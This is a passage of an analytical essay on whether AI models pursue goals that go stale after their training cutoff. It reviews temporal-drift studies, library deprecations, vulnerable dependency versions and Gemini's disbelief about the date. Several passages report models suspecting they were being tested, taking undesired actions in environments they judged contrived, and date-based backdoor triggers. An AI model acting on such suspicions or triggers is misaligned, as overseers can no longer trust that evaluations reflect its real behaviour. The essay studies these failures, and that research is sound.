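These percentages compare each version with its own earlier score, so harder tweets could explain part of them. Newer versions also had more training data. To separate recency from quantity, the researchers trained one version on twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021, which gave it as much data as the fourth-quarter version. On fourth-quarter tweets, doubling the older data lowered the score from 4.565 to 4.534, while adding new data lowered it to 4.463. By that comparison, about 70 percent of the update's benefit came from the new tweets being recent.

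They also gave each version sentences with a blank to fill. For "I keep forgetting to bring a ___", the version from early 2020 ranked "bag" first. The next two versions ranked "mask" first because of the pandemic, but this lasted only about half a year, and "bag" was back on top by the end of 2020. A version frozen in the summer of 2020 would have kept ranking "mask" first, and its training data could not have shown that the change was temporary.

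*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested models on tasks other than language modelling. Its benchmark consists of data that changed naturally over the years, including school portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of scientific papers. Across 13 training methods, some of them designed for shifting data, performance fell by an average of 20 percent from the training period to later ones, and no method closed the gap.

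That average doesn't estimate what happens to a typical model, because the researchers included only datasets with a substantial drop. It shows that such drops are easy to find and hard to prevent. Their benchmark also compares a model's scores in two periods without a control for the second.

Two of their examples look like stale proxies. In the titles dataset, where a model has to infer a paper's field, the phrase "neural network attack" once pointed to computer security but later became more common in machine learning. In the other example, a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches performed remarkably well in 2008, but by 2013 it was predicting twice the true number. Searches were no longer a good guide to how many people were ill. Neither model had a goal in any interesting sense, but an agent that had learned to pursue such a feature would have gone wrong at the same time.

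### Current language models

Recent models have often been tested on later data, but few of those tests have a proper control. The nearest equivalent of the 2021 experiment is by Thomas and colleagues, who compared language models each trained on a single year of web text. Across three large datasets, the excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. Those models had 411 million parameters, so controlled evidence of this kind still comes from models far smaller than the ones people use.

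The same researchers tested two versions of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from 2026, without retraining them. Both were worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites when the article was more recent, but they were better at answering questions about more recent news stories. A fixed model can therefore appear to get worse or better over time depending on the task, which is a good reason not to quote a single rate of decay.

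In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave language models multiple-choice questions about events, such as what range President Biden's approval rating would be in on a certain day. They compared each model's accuracy on questions from before and after its release. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.66 on questions from before its release and 0.43 on questions from July and August 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.63 to 0.23, and GPT-4o from 0.62 to 0.39. The small 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fell only from 0.27 to 0.24. The researchers conclude that stronger models decline faster.

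This conclusion has two problems. First, a model could recall the answers to some of the earlier questions from its training data but had to forecast the later ones, so a drop between the two may reflect a change of task more than a loss of skill. Second, a model that scores 0.27 has little room to fall.

Zhu and colleagues also found that accuracy declined gradually in the years *before* release. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical guidelines: models up to GPT-5 chose the current answer less often for more recent guidelines, and the decline was roughly linear, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. One plausible reason is that people write about an event or a rule for years after it appears, so training data contains less about the last months before a cutoff. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions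 about statutes, describes an earlier evaluation in which eight language models often gave outdated answers because older literature dominated their training data.

A model's knowledge can thin out well before its training cutoff, so the cutoff isn't a sharp boundary. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which asks models about dated events, found that one model can have several partial cutoffs because different phases of training add different knowledge. It also found that the cutoffs developers declare can be wrong by months or even years.

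Of these studies, *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well language models can check whether a reference is genuine, comes closest to identifying a failing feature. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had rejection rates for genuine papers that were 35 to 62 percentage points higher for papers from 2024 and 2025 than for older ones. Rewording the prompt could shift the rejection rate by 10 to 37 points, so the exact sizes of these increases deserve little weight. *HALLMARK* also found that recent training data was not enough to prevent the problem.

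One explanation is that the models use familiarity as a proxy for whether a paper exists. This works fairly well for papers from before the cutoff, since a real paper is more likely than an invented one to have appeared in the training data. It fails completely for papers from after the cutoff, which the model rejects because they are new. This is an inference from the error pattern, and nobody has shown that familiarity is the feature responsible. If it is, the proxy will fail for every model that relies on it, predictably starting at that model's training cutoff.

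The way researchers write the questions can remove the decline. *Test of Time* (2025) evaluates eight leading models on questions based on scientific papers from a 26-month period. Accuracy did not fall after the cutoff when a language model wrote the questions, but it did when the researchers removed words from the same papers and asked the models to restore them. Having a language model rephrase programming problems also removed a decline that others had reported. Steady accuracy on machine-written questions is therefore weak evidence that a model handles newer material as well as older material.

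We lack a comparison of two large current models that differ only in the dates of their training data. Such a comparison would be expensive, and successive commercial models are poor substitutes because they differ in many other ways. None of these studies of recent models traces an error to a particular feature that stopped working. Evidence of that kind comes from much simpler systems.

### Portraits, product reviews and scientific papers

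Holzinger and Colletti compare many kinds of neural network on three datasets. The first is the collection of school portraits described earlier. The second is a sample of 300,000 Amazon product reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the model predicts each review's star rating from its text. The third is a set of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025, which the model assigns to one or more of seven subjects.

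They divide each timeline into periods and train a new copy of every model on all the data up to each period. They then test each copy on every period, both earlier and later. The results form a *drift matrix*, in which the entry Mᵢⱼ is the performance on period j of the copy trained up to period i. From the matrix they calculate a *decay score*:

decay = (average of Mᵢᵢ) − (average of Mᵢⱼ over all j > i).

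The first term is performance on unseen examples from the last period in the training data, and the second is performance on everything later. A positive score means performance fell. For the reviews, they measure error instead of accuracy, so they reverse the subtraction.

On the portraits, the best convolutional networks, which recognize small local patterns anywhere in an image, started near 92.8 percent accuracy and lost about 14 points on later years. The smallest multilayer perceptron, which takes in the whole image as one list of numbers and has no built-in assumptions about its layout, started near 69.3 percent and lost only 7.1 points. Networks with fixed weights from earlier training on other images and a small new layer on top lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

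Holzinger and Colletti conclude that what makes a network accurate on data from its training period also makes its accuracy fall faster on later data. A convolutional network learns the details that most sharply distinguish the two sexes in the training years, and those details change with fashion. The plain network relies on coarser features that change less over time.

Their own figures are a reason for some caution. The data has about as many boys as girls, so guessing would score about 50 percent, and a network that starts at 69 percent has only 19 points to lose. We can calculate what share of its advantage over guessing each network lost.

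| Network | Parameters | Accuracy in own period | Accuracy in later years | Points lost | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small plain | 98,000 | about 69% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| Large plain | 2.1 million | about 85% | 72.7% | 12.2 | 35% |
| Small convolutional | 94,000 | about 87% | 74.7% | 12.3 | 33% |
| Large convolutional | 2.1 million | about 93% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |

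By this measure the convolutional networks aged slightly better. The large one was still the most accurate of all 21 networks on later years, so it would be the right one to choose. Much of the apparent difference between the two designs is due to size, because the large plain network lost only 1.5 points less than the convolutional network of the same size. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the networks for capacity and that design and size are partly confounded.

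The reviews support their conclusion better. Error here is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, averaged so that each star rating counts equally. Recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, had some of the lowest errors on reviews from their own period, with the best at 0.68. Feed-forward networks that average the words together and ignore their order started at about 0.76. On later reviews, the recurrent networks' errors grew by 0.106 to 0.128, or roughly 15 to 18 percent, and the feed-forward networks' errors grew by 0.075 to 0.089, or roughly 10 to 12 percent. The networks that fit their own period more closely therefore got worse faster.

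It rarely changed which network was best, though. Among models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, the recurrent networks ended up worse than the feed-forward ones on later reviews, with an average error of 1.10 against 0.99. When the training data ran to early 2017 or later, the recurrent networks stayed ahead.

On the scientific papers, no design declined faster than the rest. The networks trained for the task all started between about 97 and 98 percent on a measure of how well they ranked papers by subject, and each family lost around 3 points. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the networks' shared input, a numerical representation of the text produced by RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. That representation already contained most of what the networks needed to recognize a topic, so none could gain by relying on details peculiar to one period. But a network "trained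 up to 2008" was therefore using a representation learned from later text, so the experiment may understate how much a system confined to text from 2008 or earlier would have lost.

### Did the most useful features fail first?

Holzinger and Colletti made *saliency maps*, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part of the image, to see what the portrait networks relied on. With training data up to 1950, the convolutional network responded to scattered areas of the cheeks and mouth. With data up to 1970, it responded mostly to two spots at the eyes. The plain network responded to the whole picture in both cases, including the background.

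They take this as a sign that the fragility comes from the features that best separated the classes in one period, which they say were often the first to lose their meaning. If they are right, this matters for proxy goals, because training favours those features. In the software example, reputation could be both the assistant's most useful feature and the one most exposed to change.

The maps show where a network is sensitive, but not what it detects there (it could be make-up, eyebrows, glasses or the lighting) or whether the eyes became less informative later. Holzinger and Colletti call their analysis descriptive and say they did not isolate the cues responsible. A direct test would be to cover the eyes in portraits from each decade and measure how much accuracy falls. If the eyes had stopped being informative, covering them would reduce the accuracy of a network trained on portraits up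 to 1970 much less on later portraits than on those from its own period.

These networks are also classifiers, not agents with goals. A network that labels a portrait doesn't pursue long hair or take any action that could produce it. They show only that training can find a feature that works and that the world can then change it. In the experiments with game-playing agents, a system does act to obtain a feature that no longer matters, but the researchers made that change themselves.

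Across these studies, the features that fail early are tied to particular people, events, fashions and vocabulary. More general patterns last longer, and tasks in which the prompt contains everything relevant can be barely affected. This is only a tendency in a handful of datasets, and it offers limited reassurance about proxies, because it isn't obvious whether a package's reputation, for example, is more like a fashion or a general pattern.

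### Later data may simply be harder

One network's accuracy on the school portraits appears to fall sharply around 1970, from about 99 percent in the period it was trained on to 77 percent in later years. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that much of this drop occurred because portraits of the two sexes had come to look more alike, rather than because the network was out of date. Even a network trained on the new portraits, they argue, would have made more mistakes. Longer hair on young men is an obvious possible cause of the resemblance, though neither they nor Holzinger and Colletti test it.

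Their remedy is to compare the old model with one trained on the target period. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t, the *temporal transfer ratio* is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

which they cap at 1. A ratio near 1 means that an old model does almost as well as a new one. They derive two further measures from the same comparison. The *temporal adaptation score* divides a model's average accuracy over the next several periods by the average accuracy of models trained on those periods. The *stability horizon* is the greatest number of periods ahead at which the ratio is still at or above a chosen threshold.

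For the apparent collapse around 1970, the adaptation score was about 90 percent, meaning that the old network's 77 percent accuracy was about nine-tenths of what up-to-date networks achieved. Their accuracy was therefore about 86 percent, so roughly 13 of the 22 points lost came from harder portraits and 9 from the old network being out of date. Harder portraits explain more than half of the drop in this case, but a substantial effect of age remains. The 90 percent score also somewhat overstates how well the old network did, because guessing alone would have scored 58 percent on the same scale.

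Holzinger and Colletti's tables support the same conclusion. Their large convolutional network scored 97.1 percent on portraits from 1944 after training up to that year, but only 85.9 percent on portraits from 1978 after training up to 1978, despite having far more data by then. The 1978 version scored 91.4 percent on later years. Its decay score is negative because the 1978 portraits were unusually difficult and later ones were easier. The average decay of 14 points combines periods like this with others in which accuracy fell steeply.

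Later data can become easier for other reasons too. Zhu and colleagues found that new scientific abstracts became markedly easier for language models to predict around March 2024. They suggest people had begun to write more like the models. A model could seem to improve during such a period even though its knowledge was becoming more outdated.

Iovine and colleagues also applied their measures to models that identify land use from satellite images. One method had the highest accuracy in its own period, 32.8 percent, but an adaptation score of only 63 percent. Continuing to train on new images gave almost the same initial accuracy, 32.5 percent, and a score of 76 percent. These results support the idea that a model's accuracy at launch doesn't predict how well it will last more clearly than the portraits do, because the adaptation score accounts for harder data.

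Their estimates of how long a model remains usable are less convincing. Continued training gave an average stability horizon of 5.1 years, but at the threshold they used, 0.6, a model counts as stable until it loses more than 40 percent of what an up-to-date one could achieve. A third measure, the *drift horizon*, is the time until a decline becomes clearly detectable. It was around six years for most methods, and the researchers interpreted this as a common limit. However, they could only look six years ahead and recorded a 7 whenever they detected no decline, which happened for eight of the ten starting years with continued training. The drift horizon also uses raw changes in accuracy instead of the ratio, so it doesn't separate ageing from harder data.

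The findings of Lazaridou and colleagues and the yearly comparison by Thomas and colleagues hold despite this confound, because both compare an old model with an up-to-date one on the same text. The 20 percent drop in Yao and colleagues' benchmark and the fall in forecasting accuracy after release don't come from such a comparison, so the confound may have affected them. Three of these studies use the same school portraits, so their agreement about those portraits is not independent confirmation.

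However, a control can hide a failing proxy. In the invented case described earlier, volunteers maintain fewer packages than before, and the chance that a reputable package is safe falls from about 98 to 81 percent. Suppose the company retrains the assistant on current data but still lets it see only reputation. Reputable packages are probably still the safest it can identify, so it makes the same recommendations as the old version, and 81 percent of them are safe. The transfer ratio is exactly 1. By that measure, the old assistant has not aged and the whole decline is due to harder data, even though reputation has become a worse guide to security. The ratio measures whether retraining on the same kind of information would help, but the company's customers are more concerned with the fall from 98 to 81 percent.

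## Has any model been seen pursuing a stale goal?

No published case clearly shows a model pursuing a goal that went stale after its training cutoff. Some come close but fall short for different reasons. A model's behaviour should meet four conditions to count as pursuing a stale goal.

- The model works competently toward some end that we can identify.
- At the training cutoff, working toward that end was right.
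- Because the world has changed since the cutoff, it is now wrong.
- The model keeps working toward it after learning of the change.

Lower accuracy on later data doesn't by itself meet these conditions. The last condition is the hardest to check, because a model shown new facts may reject them and so still have a stale belief. It may also accept the facts but be unable to act on them, in which case it lacks an ability. The software assistant would meet the last condition if it agreed that attackers had taken over a package, showed that it could install a safe alternative when told to, and still chose the compromised package when left to decide.

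### Functions that libraries have replaced

Most of the relevant data comes from programming. A software library is a collection of functions that other programs can call. Its maintainers sometimes *deprecate* a function, meaning they advise against using it, usually name a replacement, and plan to remove it later. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, deprecated the function torch.gels in August 2019 in favour of torch.lstsq, which it deprecated in June 2021 in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq. Such changes are easy to study because each has a date and a known right answer.

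Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of deprecated and replacement functions from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 pieces of real code that called one function or the other, cut each piece off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line. Depending on the model, 9 to 23 percent of completions used either function, and 25 to 37 percent of those used the deprecated one.

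These rates depended heavily on the code in the prompt. Among completions that contained either function, the models used the deprecated one in 70 to 90 percent of cases when the original programmer had used it, but in only 9 to 18 percent when the programmer had used the replacement. So the models mostly matched the surrounding code, which is roughly what developers train a completion model to do and doesn't suggest a preference for old functions. The 9 to 18 percent is more troubling because the surrounding code was up to date.

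The models may have relied on habit where the surrounding code gave few clues about which function to use. When PyTorch moved its linear algebra functions, it renamed them but programmers used them the same way, so the lines before a call looked much the same for old and new functions. The models used the deprecated function 50 to 70 percent of the time for PyTorch, compared with less than 20 percent for NumPy, where the code around old and new functions differed more. The relationship is loose, however, because the surrounding code differed just as much for seaborn, a plotting library, and its rates still ranged from 20 to 60 percent.

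Many of these deprecations also happened before the models' training ended. The training data probably contained both the old functions and their replacements, so using the old ones was often already wrong at the cutoff. A model can learn an outdated habit from outdated examples even if nothing changes after the cutoff.

The researchers then took the cases where a model had used a deprecated function in up-to-date code, and added a comment telling it to use the replacement. This corrected 97 percent of the cases for GPT-3.5 and 96 percent for the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, but only 26 percent for the smallest model, CodeGen 350M. The larger CodeGen models reached 66 and 77 percent. The old function persisted most in the least capable model, which suggests that the model failed to follow the comment. A stale goal should persist even in a model that can follow the comment.

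### Changes made after the cutoff

A later study, *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026), deals with the timing problem by testing eleven models with training cutoffs before December 2023 on 270 library changes released after that date. The changes were 45 deprecations, 128 modifications (such as a changed parameter) and 97 new functions. For each change, the model had to write a short program using the updated function, given either a brief description of the change or that description plus the function's new documentation.

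The deprecations are the closest to a stale goal. When the models had only the description, which named the replacement, they used it 59 percent of the time on average. Adding documentation raised the rate to 95 percent. It rose to 99 percent when the researchers also told the models to reason before writing and then check their code for the deprecated function. The table gives the rates for six of the models.

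| Model | Description only | With documentation | With documentation, reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 20% | 87% | 98% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 16% | 89% | 100% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 44% | 91% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 69% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 100% | 100% |

In the first column, CodeLlama 13B failed to follow a plain notice five times out of six. Adding the new function's documentation often changed its choice, even though a list of parameters gives no further argument against the old function. That is hard to explain if the model had a goal of using the old function. It seems more likely that the model gave too little weight to a single sentence.

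Across all 270 changes and eleven models, 195 of 2,970 programs still ignored the update even with documentation, reasoning and a self-check. Ashik and colleagues attribute 16 percent of these failures to a model using only the old function, which is about 32 programs, or 1 percent of the total. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the failures. Its judgments about whether a program had adopted an update agreed with human ones only 91 percent of the time, so the 1 percent is too small to interpret.

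Each case needs a closer look. In one of the remaining failures, researchers asked GPT-4o mini to demonstrate numpy.unique_values, a function introduced in 2024, and gave it the documentation. The model called the older numpy.unique instead and used the new function's name for a variable. It disobeyed the instruction, but nothing had changed to make the older function a bad choice. numpy.unique still works, so a user who only wanted the unique values would have got them.

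The models had much more trouble using the updated functions correctly. Even with documentation, only 66 percent of the programs that adopted an update ran without an error. Many of the failures came from wrong parameters or assumptions about what the function would return. In these cases, the model pursued the right goal but lacked the skill to achieve it, which is the reverse of goal misgeneralization.

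The prompt in this experiment also tells the models to use the updated function, so the result measures whether they follow an instruction. A model that prefers the old function might use the updated one when told to, but return to the old one when a user just asks for a program that does some job. The models are old, and none is close to the current frontier.

Newer models still have trouble with changing libraries. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models know which functions belong to which version of a library. Accuracy falls for newer versions on functions that change between versions, but stays nearly flat on stable functions. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family follow the same downward trend as smaller ones. Stating the required version in the prompt brought no measurable improvement in any model family. This isn't clear evidence of persistence, because a model that never learned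 what changed between versions couldn't make use of the version number.

Access to search doesn't always help either. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), another test of version-specific code, describes a coding assistant that could search the internet but still wrote the wrong call to compute a Bessel function, a standard function in physics and engineering. This single failure doesn't show whether the assistant preferred an older answer or searched poorly. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (September 2026) still treated outdated function calls as an open problem and explored removing them from a model's learned knowledge.

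### Popular versions with known security holes

The study closest to the software assistant example is about library versions. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a thousand programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside every library their code imported. Depending on the model, 37 to 56 percent of the answers included at least one version with a publicly known vulnerability.

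The models tended to name the same versions. For requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75 percent of the version numbers were 2.31.0, though the library has more than 50 published versions. The versions were also old, with a median release date between 9 and 31 months before each model's training cutoff. The gap was longest for Qwen3.5, which had the most recent cutoff. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that a version accumulates mentions in documentation and project files for years after its release, so models learn to name versions that were once popular, much as the software assistant learned to rely on reputation.

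This isn't a stale goal, mainly because of when the vulnerabilities became public. For each model, between 72 and 91 percent of them were public before its cutoff. A stale goal must once have been right, but these versions were already bad choices when training ended, so the models had learned a poor rule from the start. The remaining vulnerabilities became public after the cutoff. The models had no way of knowing about those, and a goal counts as stale only if the model has learned of the change.

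The headline rates also overstate how badly the models chose. The most common vulnerable version in the results is Django 6.0.1, with 400 entries across all ten models. Django, a library for building websites, reached that version in January 2026, after the cutoffs of nearly all of the models. When a model named no version, the researchers filled in the latest release as of February 2026, which probably accounts for most of these entries. In one answer format, GPT-5.4 gave version numbers for 95 percent of the libraries, and 46 percent of its answers contained a vulnerable version. In another, it gave them for only 6 percent, so nearly all the rest were the latest release, yet 28 percent of its answers still contained a vulnerable version. The benchmark also includes only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability.

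The researchers also tried telling the models to choose safe versions, which made no meaningful difference. The instruction didn't identify the safe versions, so a model that wanted to comply may not have known which to choose. An assistant that pursued popularity and ignored security would also have produced this result. When the researchers supplied version constraints from an outside source, exposure to vulnerabilities fell substantially, so the models did use specific information when they had it. It would have been more revealing to tell the models that version 2.31.0 of requests has a known vulnerability and then leave the choice to them.

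### Gemini 3 and the date

Models can also resist new facts directly. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model, whose pre-training data ended in 2024, insisted that it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it accused him of trying to trick it and listed details in the images that it claimed proved they were AI-generated. It accepted the date and apologized after he realized that its search tool was off and turned it on. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) also reported the exchange, but both articles rely on Karpathy's own account.

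The model held on to a belief, rather than a goal, despite the evidence. Its apparent aim, to avoid endorsing false claims about the date, was as appropriate in 2025 as in 2024. Its behaviour changed when the belief did. The episode also shows that "given the new facts" is too loose a description for an experiment. The model believed articles from the search tool but not articles from the user, though both may report the same events. An experimenter who pasted in a news story and saw no change in behaviour might conclude that the model had a stale goal when it had not believed the story.

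A model can also repeat the right date without applying it. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user's complaint on Google's developer forum about the earlier Gemini 2.5, describes how the model treated dates in 2025 as a fault in the computer's clock. When the user questioned this, it apologized and then placed 3 April 2025 about a year in the future. In another complaint, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, the model gave 3 April 2025 as the current date but, in the same answer, objected that a document described fires in January 2025 as a past event. Asking a model for the date is therefore not enough to establish that it has accepted that time has passed.

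Gemini 3 sometimes went further and doubted that its situation was real. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a forum post from November 2025, describes using the model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The instructions at the start of the conversation gave the correct date, but the model's visible reasoning treated that date as being in the future and GPT-5 as an invented product, and concluded that it should edit the newsletter as fiction. According to the post, the model also often assumed that it was being tested when it was not.

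The problem persisted in February 2026, even with search turned on. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had treated news reports dated 2026 that mentioned a second Trump term as signs of satire or an alternate reality. When asked about surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the clock was wrong, whether the user wanted a forecast presented as news, and whether it was being tested. The user who published these exchanges found its final answers nearly always reasonable, so the stale belief had affected how the model understood its task much more than what it told the user.

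### How a stale belief can change behaviour

Even if a model's goals stay the same, a stale belief can change which of its learned behaviours it uses. Training teaches a language model to respond differently in different situations. It should report facts when someone asks for the news and invent them when someone asks for a story. If k is the kind of situation (a real request, a piece of fiction or a test), the probability of an action is

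P(action | input) = Σₖ P(action | input, k) P(k | input).

The first factor on the right describes what the model does in each kind of situation, including which goals it pursues there. The second is the model's estimate of which situation it is in. Temporal drift can make the second factor inaccurate without changing the first.

A date after the cutoff could easily do this. In the training data, such a date appears in science fiction, forecasts, invented test cases and the occasional mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the requests in training are fiction or tests, that 2 percent of those carry a date after the cutoff, and that only 0.01 percent of real requests do. The probability that a request with such a date is fiction or a test is then

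(0.05 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91.

During training, it was sound to infer from a date after the cutoff that a request was fictional. After release, nearly every real request has such a date, so the date is hardly any evidence of fiction. A frozen model that still made this inference would keep doubting real requests. The late date resembles a stale proxy, but the model uses it to form a belief and doesn't pursue it as a goal.

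Gemini has taken undesired actions in behavioural tests while reasoning that the environment was contrived, because it saw the environment as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means or as a simulation without consequences. In some cases this reasoning made the undesired actions more frequent. If a date long after its training cutoff led a model to conclude that a real task was contrived, it might take similar actions there. An observer who saw the model behave well in 2025 and badly in 2027 could then suspect a stale goal when the model had only mistaken a real task for a contrived one.

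Some evidence suggests that models represent their training cutoff internally. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models to tell past events from events after the cutoff, with about 90 percent accuracy. This doesn't mean that the models' behaviour depends on the cutoff. To learn whether late dates make models suspect a test, researchers could send the same request many times, change only the date, and count how often the model's reasoning mentions a test or a fiction. The evidence about Gemini consists of individual users' reports, which show that the behaviour occurs but not how often, or whether the date alone causes it.

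### Old bird names and the nineteenth century

A fine-tuning experiment suggests that training a model on a narrow set of outdated answers can make it behave more generally as if it were in an earlier period. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to answer with outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

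The training examples were equally consistent with using old names for birds and with answering questions on any subject as someone in the nineteenth century would. CoinRun had the same kind of ambiguity. The result also suggests that the model had already learned to associate facts and ways of speaking from the same period, so a few examples could elicit the others.

If values are tied to a time period along with facts, a model that answers from the wrong period could also apply that period's standards. A mistaken belief about the date might then bring back a stale target, such as an old norm that the model had learned to set aside. Correcting the date might also bring in newer standards, but only ones the model has learned, and its training data contains none from after the cutoff.

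The experiment doesn't show a stale goal. The researchers changed the model's weights while the world stayed the same, and answering like a Victorian was already wrong at the model's cutoff. The jump was also more than a century, while a deployed model is usually only a few years out of date. Texts from 2023 and 2026 differ much less, so the associations may be too weak to have a similar effect.

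### An experiment that could find a stale goal

No published experiment appears to follow a model's goal across a real change in the world while also checking that the model accepts the new facts and can act on them. The programming studies come close, and would meet all these conditions with a few changes to their design.

The experimenters would use pairs of packages that do the same job. In each pair, the better-known package was a secure choice at the model's cutoff, but attackers have since taken it over. The model would receive an ordinary request, such as to write a program that resizes images, and a folder of documents that includes a security warning about the compromised package. Nobody would tell it which package to use. Afterwards, the experimenters would ask what the warning said, whether it was genuine and which package was safer. They would also ask for a second program that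 used the lesser-known package. They would count only cases in which the model answered correctly and the second program worked.

Some models may simply pay too little attention to warnings. To allow for this, the experimenters could run the same tasks with invented package names, which have no reputation from training. The measure of interest is

D = P(compromised | familiar name) − P(compromised | invented name),

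where each term is the share of counted cases in which the model chose the compromised package. Suppose a model chose it in 18 percent of 400 cases with familiar names and in 3 percent of 400 cases with invented ones. D would be 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 points. Carelessness about warnings in general couldn't explain a difference of that size, because it would affect both sets of tasks.

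A positive result would not settle whether the model was pursuing a goal, because it might have written a familiar name out of habit. Obstacles can help distinguish habit from pursuit of a goal. Suppose the package registry has removed the compromised package, so the model's first attempt to install it fails. A model acting on habit would probably turn to the alternative. If it instead searched for a copy on another site, changed the settings that blocked the installation and carried on, it would show the same kind of skill as the CoinRun agent that got past every enemy on its way to the wrong place.

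The experimenters would also need to find out which goal the model was pursuing. They could change the download counts and reviews in the documents to give the alternative the better reputation. If the model switched, it was following current reputation, but if it stayed with the old name, it had probably learned a fixed list of packages. Repeating the tasks with packages that attackers had taken over *before* the cutoff would help show whether the timing matters. A model that made the same mistake with those packages would have learned a bad rule from the beginning, as the models that recommended old library versions seem to have done.

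## Would a model that knows the world has changed still pursue the old goal?

There is a good argument that capable models will mostly correct stale goals themselves, because they don't have to rely on what they learned before their cutoff. The software assistant can search for security advisories, read a package's recent history and notice that its maintainers have left. It doesn't need to learn a new meaning of "secure", because an attack only changes which packages are secure. As models get better at finding and weighing current information, they should need less help to keep up. The programming experiments give this some support, since models nearly always switched to a replacement function once they had its documentation.

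The argument assumes that the assistant's goal is security and that it lacks only facts. More knowledge helps a system reach whatever goal it has, but doesn't necessarily change that goal.

### Goals that follow beliefs and goals that do not

A goal *fixed by description*, such as "keep this software secure", is directed at whatever currently meets the description. When the model's beliefs about what meets it change, the model's choices change too. A goal *fixed on a feature*, such as "use these packages", is directed at the feature itself, so new information about the packages' security does not change the goal.

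Suppose the assistant has to choose between a familiar package, which it thinks is 98 percent likely to be secure, and a lesser-known one, which it thinks is 95 percent likely to be secure. It then reads a warning that attackers have taken over the familiar package, believes it, and lowers its estimate for that package to 2 percent. Weeks later, the news spreads and the package's reputation collapses. The table shows what the assistant would choose under three goals.

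| Goal | Before the attack | After reading the warning | After the news spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use whatever is most likely to be secure | Familiar | Lesser-known | Lesser-known |
| Use whatever has the best reputation now | Familiar | Familiar | Lesser-known |
| Use the packages on this list | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar |

The assistant's beliefs about the two packages are the same in every row, so a quiz on the facts couldn't distinguish the three goals. The goal in the middle row is also defined by a description, and it updates as the world changes, but the description is wrong. The optimistic argument therefore holds only if the model's goal both follows its beliefs and picks out the right thing.

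In some systems, beliefs and goals are separate components. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent from 2018 that learns one model of how the world responds to its actions and another of how much reward each situation brings. Simplified to a single step, it scores an action a in situation s by

value(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) r(s′),

where the sum runs over the situations s′ that might follow, p is how likely each is, and r is how much reward the agent expects there. The news of an attack changes p. It leaves r alone, because r comes from past training. If r is high for secure software, the change in p is enough to redirect the agent. If r is high wherever a familiar name appears, learning that the package is insecure won't redirect it. Language models have no such separate parts built in, and Ngo and colleagues treat it as an open question how far models of that kind plan towards goals at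 all.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, draw a related distinction between two ways a model could end up with the right objective. The model could contain a complete copy of what training selects for, or its objective could "point to" information about this that the model picks up from its surroundings. They note that a model with a complete copy has no incentive to change its objective in light of anything it learns. That is an advantage if the developers' standards never change, but if they do, the copy becomes a stale target, however accurate it was.

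Carlsmith doubts that the distinction is real. A model that values gold coins "directly" presumably does so through its concept of a gold coin, which is part of its picture of the world, so it seems to be pointing too. Carlsmith quotes a comment in which Hubinger says he expects goals to be pointers in roughly this sense, almost by necessity. For temporal drift, we can leave open how a model stores its goal, because the difference shows up in whether its choices change with its beliefs.

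### Why training might favour either kind

An agent saves effort by pursuing a proxy directly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child that simply dislikes pain can skip the calculation. This shortcut helps only if the link between the proxy and the real objective is fairly stable, though even an imperfect link may be worth using if the saved effort lets the agent plan better.

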